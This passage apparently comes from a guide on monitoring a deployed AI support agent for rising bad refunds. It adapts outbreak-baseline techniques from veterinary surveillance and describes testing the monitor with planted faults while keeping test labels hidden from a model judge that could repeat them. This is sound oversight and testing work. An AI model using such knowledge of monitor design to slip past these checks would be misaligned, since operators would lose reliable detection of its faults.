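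Disease surveillance has a temporary way to keep outbreaks out of the baseline. In *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, Dórea, McEwen and colleagues (2013) monitored daily requests for cattle tests at a laboratory in Ontario. They left a ten-day gap between the control charts' baseline and the day being checked, so that the start of an outbreak would not immediately count as normal. When a count raised an alarm, their software stored the alarm limit in the baseline instead of the actual count.

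They tested this with pairs of simulated outbreaks ten days apart. A basic control chart's detection of outbreak days fell by 24.3% from the first outbreak to the second without the replacement, and by 12.6% with it.

Suppose the support agent makes 200 bad refunds a week for three weeks, then 330 in the fourth. The four-week average rises to about 233, and the alarm limit rises from 247 to 284. A second fault that causes 270 bad refunds in a week would then not raise an alarm. If the operator stores the old limit of 247 instead of 330 for the fourth week, the alarm limit rises only to 261, and the second fault raises an alarm.

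The replacement doesn't help with a slow fault that never raises an alert, but a longer gap between the baseline and the week under examination does. If the support agent's four-week baseline ended eight weeks before that week, the 2% weekly rise would reach the limit in about week 14. However, a legitimate change would also keep raising alerts for about two months.

Neither method removes a fault that began before the measurements. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the decline began with the first turn of each dialogue, so the baseline period already included it. To find such a fault, the operator has to compare the baseline with an outside standard, such as the companies' written policies.

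### Testing the monitor with planted faults

When a monitor raises no alerts, the agent may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. In the same study, one standard detector never raised an alert because the researchers' program left out part of the formula. Another could not raise one before turn 40, although the first planted change came at turn 34.

The operator can find such problems by planting harmless faults. For single sessions, it can use invented shoppers and a payment tool that confirms refunds without paying them. For companies and the whole deployment, it can add invented bad sessions to a copy of the records and run the monitor on that copy:

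| Planted fault | Method | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| A refund after the return period | 100 test sessions with different products and wording | Share detected, and time to the alert |
| A deleted 30-day limit | Nine extra bad refunds a week at each of 20 companies, one company at a time | Share of companies flagged, and days to the alert |
| A slow rise | 2% more bad refunds each week for 26 weeks, repeated with different random samples | Share of series detected, and week of the alarm |

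If the monitor detects 81 of the 100 test sessions, the operator should also report the 95% range for the true detection rate, about 72% to 87%. The operator should set a deadline for detection and count every later detection as a miss, because averaging the delay over only the detected faults can make a poor monitor look fast. Dórea and colleagues counted a simulated outbreak as missed if their system had not detected it by the outbreak's peak. They also varied the outbreaks' shape, size and length, since a method that finds sudden jumps may miss gradual increases. The operator should report false alarms from the same test, because lower thresholds improve both the detection rate and the delay.

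Planted sessions must not end up in the real totals or the next baseline. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that marks each planted fault in the trace with the attribute `llmmas.fault.injected=true`, so the faults are easy to count and remove. But a model judge that sees this label could repeat it. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept their labels in a separate file and removed all signs of the planting from the traces. The support agent's operator should do the same and not tell reviewers which sessions are tests.

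Planted faults are often more obvious than real ones, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. The operator can make the test harder by copying details from past failures, such as a late return that the shopper describes as damaged, and should repeat the test after every change to the monitor. AWS recommends practising isolation every quarter. The operator can start that exercise with a planted fault to check that an alert blocks the refund tool.
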